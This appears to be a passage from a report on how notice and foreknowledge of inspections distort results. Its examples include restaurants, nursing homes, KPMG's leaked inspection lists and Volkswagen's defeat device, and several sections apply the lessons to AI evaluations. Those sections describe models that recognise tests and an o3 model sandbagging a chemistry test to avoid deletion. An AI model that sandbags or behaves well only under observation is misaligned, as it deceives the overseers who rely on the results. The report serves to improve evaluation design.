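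Restaurants that received an announced visit did better in two critical categories in unannounced inspections after the visit than in those before it. The share of inspections with a citation for letting raw food contaminate other food fell from 20% to 9%. The share in which the person in charge did not know enough about preventing illness fell from 43% to 30%. Restaurants without an announced visit showed no significant change in either category over the same period.

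The study was not randomised, and five other critical categories did not improve significantly. With eleven categories compared, one could appear to improve by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall in cross-contamination. Complaints about restaurants that had received an announced visit rose from 25.8 to 39.1 per thousand restaurant-months. Reske and colleagues think these restaurants were larger and that the visits may have encouraged people to report illness, but could not establish this.

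Inspectors recorded a median of two critical violations per announced visit, compared with four in the earlier surprise inspections of restaurants in the programme. Restaurants may have cleaned up for the appointment, or inspectors may have spent the time teaching instead of writing citations. Either way, the count from an announced visit was a poor measure of the restaurant's usual state, even though the visit seems to have improved some of its practices.

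### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for Americans. For years, its inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, but foreign factories could get up to 12 weeks' notice, which may have let them fix problems before inspectors arrived, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

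The FDA announces its visits in only a few domestic programmes, where it does so to make sure that the right records and staff are available. This concern is stronger abroad, where an inspector who finds the production line shut has wasted a much longer trip.

The FDA first tried unannounced foreign inspections in 2014 and paused the pilot a year later, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). RAPS's *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections* reports that Congress revived the idea in its spending bill for 2022, partly because lawmakers thought it unfair to warn foreign firms of inspections but not American ones. The new pilot started in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, it had covered 114 inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced), according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025).

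The pilot could have shown how much notice matters because it included both kinds of visit in the same countries. In 2022, GAO recommended that the FDA follow leading practices in designing it. But in January 2025 the agency was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. The FDA's May 2025 announcement that it would expand unannounced inspections to more countries included no results from the pilot.

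The announcement said that inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had weeks to prepare. The factories themselves may differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of notice, but it does show that weeks of notice are not enough to hide everything. Some problems in a drug factory are probably like the broken refrigerators in Las Vegas, which a manager may know about but be unable to fix before the visit.

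### Why the results differ

The effect of advance notice depends a good deal on how quickly an organisation can change what the inspector measures. Kitchen staff can correct their habits within an hour, and a nursing home can call in extra nurses for a day. The homes that Chen and Dillender studied also vaccinated more residents against flu and pneumonia around inspections, but vaccination rates took up to two weeks to return to normal, because vaccinated residents stay vaccinated until they leave. An improvement that is hard to undo outlasts the inspection, even if the home made it only to impress the inspector.

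The consequences of a bad result also matter. Counties reduced pollution on monitored days mainly when they were close to breaking the limit. Nursing homes with poor earlier ratings added more staff during inspections than homes with good ones, and for-profit homes added more than non-profits. In the Danish trial, where a bad result had no consequences, notice made no measurable difference.

Organisations also put their effort where an inspector will see it. Chen and Dillender examined how homes responded to citations for 14 specific faults. Some citations led to lasting improvement, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. Hospitals may find it harder to temporarily improve indicators that depend on established routines than to put more nurses on duty for an inspection, which could be another reason for the Danish result.

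Minneapolis differs from the other cases because its visits included teaching, so it is hard to tell whether the notice itself helped. An appointment ensures that the manager is there to talk, but an inspector could also teach during a surprise visit, and the study did not compare the two. A regulator could follow the city's example by scheduling one visit to help the restaurant and making a later, unannounced visit to assess it.

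### What an AI developer can change within days

Developers can also change some properties of an AI system in the time between notice and audit, but not others. The examples here are hypothetical, and studies of kitchens and nursing homes are not evidence that AI developers make such changes.

Filters are among the easiest things to change. A filter typically gives each question or answer a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, so a developer can make it stricter by lowering the threshold. It could do this for a single customer's account and reverse the change the next day. The developer can also edit the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, at any time. It could add a paragraph telling the model to be especially careful about biology before the evaluation and remove it within a week afterward.

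A company can add staff temporarily, as nursing homes do, and it can also produce documents quickly. Within a few days, a developer can write an incident response procedure that nobody has ever followed. A long run of dated records from real incidents is much harder to produce on demand, so it is better evidence than the procedure.

Before an audit, a developer can change some parts of its security faster than others. Removing a hundred people from the list of those allowed to copy a model can take only an afternoon, but rebuilding the computer systems that store the model may take months.

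A model's general skill at programming or biology comes from long and expensive training, so a few weeks' notice does not give a developer time to build a very different model. But the developer can change the model's test scores much faster. Limiting the model's tools or reasoning time would lower its results on a test of dangerous capabilities without making it any less capable. A few days of extra training could also teach it to refuse a narrow set of questions, while leaving the underlying knowledge available to anyone who gets around the refusal. Advance notice is therefore a smaller problem for tests of capability than for tests of filters, provided that the evaluator gets the real model, without safeguards and with good tools.

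For the properties that change quickly, shortening the notice from a month to a week would make little difference, since restaurants in Las Vegas needed only 84 minutes. Keeping the start date secret might not help much either. The inspector's presence in the building alerted those restaurants, and an evaluator who uses an account set up by the developer is just as visible from the first question. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account would be harder to spot, at least until the developer recognized them from their questions.

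## Readiness reviews and advance knowledge of what will be examined

An auditee that knows what an auditor will examine can concentrate its work there and leave the rest unchanged. Auditors sometimes share this knowledge on purpose through a readiness review, which looks for faults before the audit so that the auditee has time to fix them. An auditee can also learn what will be examined from a leak, or because the auditor keeps using the same test.

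### The first stage of a certification audit

Companies can obtain certificates for their management systems, which are the policies, procedures and records they use to manage quality, information security or AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for the bodies that issue these certificates. Under its rules, which Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) reproduces word for word, a company's first audit has two stages.

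In stage 1, the certifier reads the company's documents, talks to its staff and checks whether it has been carrying out internal audits. The certifier then gives the company a written list of "areas of concern", which are faults that could count in stage 2 as nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement). The certifier has to consider how long the company needs to resolve these concerns when setting the gap between the stages. Stage 2 takes place at the company's site and examines whether the system works in practice. The two sides agree the dates in advance, and the company learns the auditors' names in time to object to any of them.

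*Should I expect non-conformances at my stage one audit?*, from the certifier Kiwa, describes stage 1 as essentially a gap audit and tells clients to expect some faults, which Kiwa's auditors call "issues". PJR, another certifier, recommends 60 to 75 days between the stages in *What To Expect* (2021) and warns that unresolved concerns may become nonconformities. For example, if a stage 1 audit in March finds that a company has never checked who can open its customer database, the company can avoid a nonconformity by fixing this before stage 2 in May.

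Certifiers of AI management systems must also follow ISO/IEC 42006:2025. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, lists the standard's extra rules. A certifier may check a client's readiness before the audit, but the check cannot be an audit itself or lead to advice on specific solutions. During stage 1, the certifier must tell the client what further types of information and records it may examine in detail in stage 2. This gives an honest company time to find its records, but a less honest company could use the time to write records it should already have.

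Some companies also hold mock audits. Staff or hired consultants play the auditor, asking for the same records and interviewing the people the real auditor is likely to choose. The certifier cannot run the mock audit, because NABCB's checklist bars it from doing internal audits for clients or advising them on their management systems. A mock audit can uncover real faults, but it can also teach staff which answers auditors like to hear without changing how they work.

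### The case for and against readiness reviews

The main argument for a readiness review is that it prompts the company to fix its faults early. If a certifier points out in March that nobody has tested the company's backups, and the company fixes this by May, its customers are safer regardless of the certification result. A review also saves auditors from spending days at a site that lacks the basic procedures, and it helps them decide what to examine more closely in stage 2. For AI management systems, the time saved can come only from avoiding wasted audits, because a preliminary readiness check cannot justify a shorter certification audit.

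The main argument against readiness reviews is that the final result no longer shows how often faults arise. Suppose two companies each have twenty required procedures. One typically lets a single procedure lapse each year, and the other lets ten lapse. Both repair everything the certifier finds in stage 1, and both get the same clean result in stage 2. A year later, the first company probably has one lapsed procedure and the second has ten, a difference the stage 1 lists would have shown.

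Keeping both lists would solve much of this problem. European Accreditation, the association of bodies that oversee European certifiers, says in *Question 32.5 2-Stage* (2016) that certifiers need not call stage 1 faults nonconformities but should still include them in the overall report on the initial audit. But the certifier gives that report to the client, so a customer who sees only the certificate does not know how much the company had to fix.

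How much repairs before an audit matter depends on what the outsider wants to know. A customer who cares about the present state of a product loses little if the maker repairs it first. But the repairs remove the most useful evidence for a regulator who wants to know whether the company notices its own faults. In AI, testing a fixed model is closer to the customer's case, while examining a developer's security or incident reporting is closer to the regulator's.

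### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

In a certification audit, the certifier at least sees the faults before the company fixes them. The accounting firm KPMG obtained a confidential list of what its inspectors planned to examine, then fixed faults without their knowledge. The most complete account is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted.

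KPMG audits public companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of those audits each year. The board keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better inspection results a priority.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the board, Sweet copied its list of planned inspections, the focus of each one and the criteria for choosing them. He testified that David Middendorf, the KPMG partner in charge of audit quality, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet gave his new superiors the list. KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the listed audits, and there is no sign that anyone changed them. Instead, Sweet told some of the partners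 responsible why the board had chosen their audits, which helped them prepare their answers. KPMG's training materials stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer".

The next leak came on 28 March 2016, when a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion telephoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but professional standards allowed 45 days after each report to assemble the final file, so there was still time to make changes. Seven of the clients were banks in an existing KPMG programme that monitored how its auditors checked the allowance for loan losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. Senior staff reviewed the seven files again and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the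 review covered all 35 banks in the programme.

| Inspection year | What KPMG learned | State of the audits | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Planned inspections, their focus and the selection criteria | Nearly all files locked | Briefed partners |
| 2016 | Names of 13 clients | Reports issued, files still open | Reviewed and revised the files of seven banks |
| 2017 | 47 clients and the focus of the bank inspections | Audits still in progress | Warned some partners and added staff to two audits |

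According to the SEC, the 2016 effort substantially improved KPMG's inspection results. Unlike in earlier years, inspectors did not criticize how KPMG audited banks' general loan-loss allowances. They marked two of the reviewed bank audits as so good that the board wanted to learn what had made them successful. Thomas Whittle, who oversaw the firm's inspections, worried that faults would return the following year if KPMG could not get the list again, and that the firm would have trouble explaining their return.

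After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks in place of the compromised ones and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work of six. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, inspectors may have been more suspicious by then, and the six deficiencies may include loan-loss work outside the general allowance. But if each of the seven reviewed audits had a 60% chance of a deficiency, all seven would be clean only about once in 600 times, so luck is a poor explanation for the clean results.

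KPMG's overall deficiency rates cannot show the effect of the leak, because the PCAOB never published the results that the leak had improved. The trade site Going Concern lists the rates as 54% for 2014, 38% for 2015, 43% for 2016 and 50% for 2017.

The scheme ended in 2017 because a partner suspected a leak from the way Sweet warned her about a coming inspection, rather than because of a pattern in the scores. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant files. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced the penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. Auditors had shared answers, and some had edited the web link that set the pass mark, so that they passed with less than 25% of their answers correct. KPMG now locks its files within two business days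 of an audit report.

KPMG also prepared in ways that didn't depend on leaked information. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, describes how KPMG expanded the office responsible for audit quality, monitored audits in weak areas and rewarded teams for clean inspections. Monitoring 35 banks could have improved KPMG's bank audits in general, and a sample of them would then have reflected the improvement. The extra review of seven files improved only the sample, after investors had already received the audit reports. Inspectors use a few files to judge the many that nobody will inspect, but because KPMG knew which files were on the list, those files no longer represented the rest.

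The scandal may have made some audits worse for a time. McKenna and colleagues found that the quality of loan-loss reporting fell afterwards at the compromised banking clients in the monitoring programme. They suggest that KPMG may have become more lenient to avoid losing these clients. Clients whose names came out at the trial were more likely to leave KPMG over the next two years, while its other clients were not.

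### Why auditors vary their procedures

A company knows roughly when its yearly financial audit will happen, and after a few years its managers also know what the auditor usually checks. Auditing standards therefore require some procedures that managers cannot predict. Under PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors in the United States should vary their procedures from year to year. They might test accounts normally too small to matter, visit different sites, change the timing or arrive unannounced for part of the work. The international equivalent, IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires an element of unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of procedures that respond to the risk of fraud. The revised version applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

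If an auditor always checks every invoice above $100,000 and none below it, a manager who wants to invent $300,000 of sales can write four false invoices for $75,000 each without risk of the auditor checking them. If the auditor also picks 40 of the 2,000 smaller invoices at random, the manager can no longer be certain that any false invoice will go unchecked, but the chance that the sample includes at least one of the four is only about 8%. If the manager writes 40 false invoices, the chance rises to about 56%. A small unpredictable sample is therefore weak protection against a single fraud but much better protection against a widespread one.

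With this approach, the audit date can be public as long as some of the content stays secret. This suits AI evaluation, where the developer usually knows the date. An evaluator could agree on the general subject with the developer, choose the specific tasks late, and add a few that were not on the agreed list.

Changing the tasks, however, makes it harder to compare models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR dealt with this by retesting models after it expanded the set of tasks behind its time-horizon estimates. Retesting costs money and requires access to the older models. A cheaper compromise is to keep a fixed core of tasks for comparison and replace the others each time.

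### How AI developers learn what a test contains

A developer can train a model on a public benchmark's questions without meaning to, because the training data includes huge amounts of internet text that may contain the questions, the answers or close variants. A model that can browse may also look up an answer during the test. OpenAI calls this contamination and considers public and reused tests the most vulnerable to it.

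Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous capabilities looks more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. But a model looks safer than it is if it has practised on the same harmful requests that are used to test whether it refuses them.

Evaluators who keep their questions off the internet may still reveal them to the developer by reusing them. Once a question has passed through the developer's servers, anyone with access to the developer's logs may be able to read it. Reports and conversations about earlier failures also give the developer a good idea of what the next round will include.

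Developers sometimes write part of the test. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. The institute's experts still found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that made the model produce harmful content for every one of those requests. Knowing the requests did not help OpenAI protect its model, because the institute devised the attack itself. If the model had refused every request, the result would have been weaker evidence about requests that OpenAI had not chosen.

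Developers can also pay for a test to be created. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the research group Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 advanced mathematics problems that form the benchmark's core. OpenAI owns the problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI remained free to test any model on the problems and publish the results. But Epoch AI had not made the arrangement clear enough, and some mathematicians who contributed problems raised concerns.

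Epoch's response to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* says that a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from using the problems to train its models. A developer that keeps such an agreement can still benefit from the problems in other ways, such as using them to choose between versions of a model or to decide which mathematical skills to work on. Outsiders also have no practical way to check a verbal promise. None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

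The holdout set allows a partial check. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on equally difficult ones the developer has not seen, the access probably helped. Suppose there are 250 known problems and 50 unseen ones, and the model solves 60% of the known ones. A score of 40% on the unseen problems would be strong evidence of an advantage, since chance rarely produces a gap of more than 15 points with sets of this size. A score of 50% could plausibly be due to chance, so a holdout set this small will often miss a modest advantage.

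### Keeping the questions private

OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. It also advises evaluators to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A model that names a file the question does not mention, for example, has probably seen the task before.

Secrecy makes a test harder for others to examine. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from the Canadian AI Safety Institute that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, including questions about biological weapons or hacking, to prevent misuse and keep the questions out of training data. Readers then have to trust the evaluator that the hidden questions are good. The evaluator could ask a second institute to review them, though each additional reader could leak them.

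An agreement not to log the evaluator's questions, such as the one OpenAI offers, limits what the developer's staff can read later. But it does not prove that nobody kept a copy, and an outside evaluator would struggle to find out.

NIST launched a programme of blind tests in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers can voluntarily submit models for testing on data they cannot see. Outside researchers may contribute new datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warns that its first results, from a small number of tasks, should not be used to predict how models will perform elsewhere.

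Blind data should make it much harder to train for the test, but the programme does not begin with the tests that matter most for releasing a frontier model, which are those for dangerous capabilities or scheming. Developers will also receive detailed results. If the rules let a developer submit many versions, it could keep the one with the highest score, and some of that version's lead would be due to luck. Limiting the number of submissions, or using fresh questions for the final version, would prevent this.

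However, evaluators should share enough with the developer to get advice on how to run the model, which can make a test of its capabilities more accurate. According to OpenAI, performance in one of the UK institute's hacking evaluations improved by up to 59% when the models could process and write ten times as much text, and it was still rising at the top of that range. Without such advice, an evaluator might stop too early and underestimate the danger. The developer does not need to see the questions to explain which tools and settings bring out a model's best performance.

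### Models that recognise tests

Keeping test questions private does not help if the model can recognize them as a test from their style. The model could learn to do this from training material that resembles evaluations. For example, a developer that wants to make sure its model never resorts to blackmail might write several hundred practice scenarios and reward the model for behaving well in them. In each scenario, an AI reads a company's email, discovers an executive's secret and learns that the executive plans to shut it down.

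Suppose a developer trains a model not to blackmail anyone in scenarios that combine an email archive, a secret and a shutdown, and an outside evaluator then tests it with a new scenario containing the same elements. The model may have learned that blackmail is wrong, or only that it should behave well when those elements appear together. It would pass in either case, so the training has made the pass less informative, even though the developer never saw the evaluator's scenario. Evaluators can address this by testing the model in situations that do not resemble its training, but they can do so reliably only if the developer describes the training material.

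In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe how behavioural tests can be distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may act more cooperatively than it would after release, especially if it infers that it has to look safe to be released. O'Brien does not say how much of this awareness comes from training on test-like material. This matters for preparation because a developer can remove such material from training but cannot easily stop a capable model from noticing that a scenario is artificial.

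Newer models seem to be better at recognising tests and less likely to mention it. O'Brien reports UK institute results, published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, showing that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If these figures come from comparable interactions, an evaluator who counted only open remarks about being tested would miss nearly all cases of awareness. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test, because a model that classified every interaction as a test would identify every evaluation but could not behave differently in real use.

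Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In the scenario, the model had a reason to sandbag, because high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered essentially every question correctly. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. None of the comparison samples showed signs that strong.

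The scenario therefore seems to have aroused the suspicion. The good scores are fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag whenever it has an obvious motive, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed the stakes were real, because it may have realized that the evaluator was looking for sandbagging. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, did fail such a test on purpose. O'Brien describes how it worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test but submitted a failing score after reading in a note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

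Both results depended on reading the model's reasoning, so developers that want informative tests have a reason to keep it readable and share it. They also need to examine what they have trained the model to hide. METR's recommendations for assessing the risk of losing control of AI include analyzing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

### What internal auditors could check

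Someone inside the company could examine much of this without waiting for an outside evaluation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses an internal audit team that would report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Most large public companies and banks have one.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work of outside assurance into three levels: the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves. These findings go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change, and producing them can delay a release. Audits of systems cover areas such as who has access to the model and how its use is monitored, while governance audits cover who can approve or stop a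 release. Findings about systems and governance last longer. There is little evidence that outside assurance currently covers the company's governance as a whole.

Internal auditors could help with several problems that outside evaluators face. They could check whether the company deleted an evaluator's questions, compare the training material with known tests, and keep a dated list of faults from before each outside evaluation. That list would preserve the information that a readiness review normally removes from the final result. Because internal auditors are there all year, they could also see whether a repair lasted.

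The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to create an internal audit team. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. That person does not have to be an internal auditor.

An internal audit team can also become a permanent readiness review, finding faults early but mainly so that outsiders see a clean result. KPMG illustrates the risk, since the people who misused the inspection lists worked in the office responsible for the quality of its audits. Reporting to the board would give an AI company's internal auditors some protection against pressure from managers. Outside evaluators would have more reason to trust the auditors' work if they could read the original findings, including faults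 the company had since fixed, and speak to the auditors without a manager present.

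## How carmakers prepared vehicles for emissions tests

Until 2017, European carmakers knew in advance how fast a car would have to go at every second of an emissions test. They also supplied the car and often the laboratory. Much of their preparation was legal, though some was fraudulent. Drivers and researchers have measured the same models on the road, so outsiders can estimate how much the test results differed from those in ordinary use.

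### European type approval before 2017

A new car model needs type approval before anyone can sell it in the EU. A national authority certifies that a prototype meets the EU's safety, environmental and production rules, and the certificate is valid in every member state (European Court of Auditors, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal*, 2019). Companies called technical services do the testing, either in their own laboratories or on the carmaker's premises. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) notes that a carmaker could pick any of the 28 national authorities, and that technical services often just witnessed tests in the carmaker's own laboratory. The technical services were paid for this work, which gave them a reason not to be too strict.

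In the test, the car drove on rollers through a published sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The cycle lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators had last amended the procedure in the 1990s and never officially rechecked its results under real-world conditions, according to the UK Committee on Climate Change's *Vehicle emissions testing* (2015).

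The same test measured carbon dioxide (CO2), which rises in proportion to fuel use, and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which damage health. Every car had to stay under the limit for nitrogen oxides. *Closing the gap* (2016), a report by the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism, explains that the CO2 limit instead applied to the average of all the new cars a manufacturer sold. A manufacturer therefore gained from any reduction in a model's CO2 result, even if the model was already efficient.

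### What the rules let carmakers adjust

Before the laboratory test, the carmaker had to measure the car's road load, which is its resistance to motion. A driver accelerates to 130 km/h on a test track, puts the gearbox in neutral and records how quickly the car slows down. Kadijk and Ligterink (2012), in *Road load determination of passenger cars*, give the example of a 1,700 kg car that takes 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 km/h. The car loses 0.158 megajoules of kinetic energy in that time, so air and rolling resistance must be absorbing about 18.9 kilowatts. Measurements at lower speeds complete a curve of the form

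F = a + bv + cv²

where F is the resisting force, v is the speed, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. The laboratory then sets the rollers to resist the wheels with this force.

If harder tyres or a slight downhill slope let the car roll for 9.35 seconds instead, the estimated power drops by about 11%, to 16.9 kilowatts. The rollers then resist the car less during the laboratory test, even if the laboratory does everything correctly.

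Carmakers could also bake or shave the tyres to reduce friction, leave out heavy equipment such as the stereo, and keep the air conditioning off. The Committee on Climate Change stresses that the procedure permitted all of these. Kadijk and Ligterink add aligning the wheels, starting with a warm engine, and charging the battery beforehand so that the engine doesn't burn fuel to charge it. Carmakers could then subtract 4% from the final result.

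Kadijk and Ligterink, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured the road load, or resistance to motion, of six recent models set up as an ordinary driver would have them. It was on average 37% higher than the figures the manufacturers had submitted. The sample was small, but all six models had higher road loads than submitted. For older versions of two of the models, the difference was 19%. When the researchers tested five of the recent cars on rollers with realistic road loads, the cars emitted 23% more CO2 than their makers had declared. With the manufacturers' own road loads they still emitted 12% more, so road load explained only about half of the excess.

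Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'* describes a TNO study for the European Commission, which found that at least a third of the official fall in CO2, or 9 grams per kilometre, probably came from the way carmakers used the test procedure. But TNO (2016) later attributed the gap between real and official emissions more to differences between the test and real driving, such as steady high speeds, cold weather and heavier loads, than to specially prepared cars and tyres.

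This disagreement is partly about what counts as preparation. A stop-start system, which turns off the engine when the car is standing still, is fitted to the cars customers buy and saves them fuel, but it saves more in a slow test with many stops than on a motorway. A carmaker that chooses such technologies because of the test is making a lasting improvement, but a smaller one than the official figure suggests.

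### The gap between official and real fuel use

For over a decade, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, has compared official CO2 values with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and magazine tests. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 such sources, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions exceeded official ones by about 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017.

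A more recent ICCT report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the gap somewhat lower, at 4% in 2001 and 37% at its peak in 2016. Its historical figures come only from Spritmonitor, a German website where mostly private motorists log their fuel use, while the earlier estimate gave equal weight to company cars, which tend to use more fuel. Both reports show a rise of over 30 percentage points.

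Much of the official reduction in cars' CO2 emissions therefore did not occur in real driving. According to ICCT (2024), official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their emissions in real driving fell by 5.8%.

The timing suggests that carmakers were responding to the rules. ICCT (2013) found that the gap grew fastest after 2007–2008, when several countries began to tax cars by their CO2 emissions and the EU introduced mandatory limits. Tietge and colleagues report that the gap jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model and stopped growing after 2015, by which time the industry had met that year's target. Their other explanations for the plateau include falling diesel sales and the possibility that carmakers had run out of things to adjust. None of this implies fraud, and the ICCT said in 2013 that nothing in its analysis suggested that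 manufacturers had broken the law.

The gap grew much less in the United States. In a statement republished by Brave New Europe, Tietge attributed this to independent testing of cars already in use, which had been standard there for years.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Independent testing in the United States did not prevent the best-known fraud, which was Volkswagen's. The company sold diesel cars there from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

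According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. In a test on rollers, a car goes through a known pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel, which rarely happens on a road.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, measured the excess emissions without knowing about the software. They fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment probably didn't cause the high readings.

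Road measurements had raised suspicion, but it took more than another year to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The board and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models for sale until Volkswagen could explain the results, and that pressure led the company to admit to the device.

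The EPA and the California board announced the violation on 18 September 2015. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). Volkswagen soon admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the device. It later pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion fine.

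A week after the announcement, the EPA wrote to all carmakers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. It said it might use any driving cycle and conditions that a car could reasonably meet in normal use. Carmakers still had to pass the published test, but they could no longer safely cheat with software that recognised only that test.

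A regulator that borrows a car from its owner avoids testing one that the manufacturer has specially prepared. In Volkswagen's case, the regulator also had to change the test, because every affected car carried the same software, which would have detected that the car was on test rollers.

After the Volkswagen scandal, authorities in several European countries retested diesel cars from a range of manufacturers and found that almost all recent ones substantially exceeded the emissions limit on the road, some by more than ten times. European law allowed a car to reduce its pollution controls when this was necessary to protect the engine, and some manufacturers said that was why their controls weakened in cool weather. Outsiders could therefore measure the excess emissions easily but had much more trouble showing that they were illegal. National authorities had done little checking themselves,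 and Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* summarises testimony from four of them, none of which had checked cars outside the type-approval test.

### Daihatsu's altered test cars

Daihatsu, a Japanese maker of small cars owned by Toyota, cheated mainly on safety tests. In April 2023 it admitted altering the inner door lining of cars used in side-impact tests, so that they differed from the cars it sold. This affected about 88,000 vehicles, most of them for sale in Southeast Asia.

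In December 2023, an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities, affecting 64 models and dating back to 1989. Daihatsu staff had falsified data, and in some crash tests they had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's crash sensor. The company stopped shipping all its models. The committee put much of the blame on very tight development schedules, which left no time for a failed test.

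Daihatsu rechecked the affected models and said that nearly all of them met the standards. This is plausible, since staff who are short of time might fake a test that the car would have passed. But the original passes were no evidence that the cars met the standards, because an airbag on a timer inflates at the right moment whether or not the crash sensor works.

### Adjustment, selection and fraud

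Whether preparation is legal matters for punishment, but it is a poor guide to how much the preparation distorts a result. The rules allowed carmakers to charge the battery and shave the tyres, which are both temporary improvements. Testing a car without its heavy equipment is a form of selection. Volkswagen and Daihatsu both concealed what they had done, but they used different methods, which call for different checks.

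| Preparation | Legal at the time? | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Charging the battery or shaving the tyres before the test | Yes | Repeating the test on a car in ordinary condition |
| Supplying a prototype without heavy equipment | Yes | Testing a car with the equipment customers buy |
| Altering only the test car, as Daihatsu did | No | Testing a car from a showroom |
| Building test recognition into every car, as Volkswagen did | No | Testing on the road or under undisclosed conditions |

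The legal adjustments probably misled the public about fuel use more than Volkswagen's cheating did, because every carmaker in Europe could use them and they all lowered the official figures. They were also harder to stop, because regulators could prosecute Volkswagen under existing law but had to write a new test procedure to deal with carmakers charging the battery before a test.

### A new cycle, road tests and checks on cars in use

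The EU had been working on a new procedure since 2007, and the scandal sped up the reforms. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP) became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It is still a laboratory test with a published cycle, but it lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, reaches 131 km/h and takes optional equipment into account. The regulation that introduced it (European Commission, 2017) was meant to reduce the scope for adjustments and make enough technical data available for outsiders to reproduce a test.

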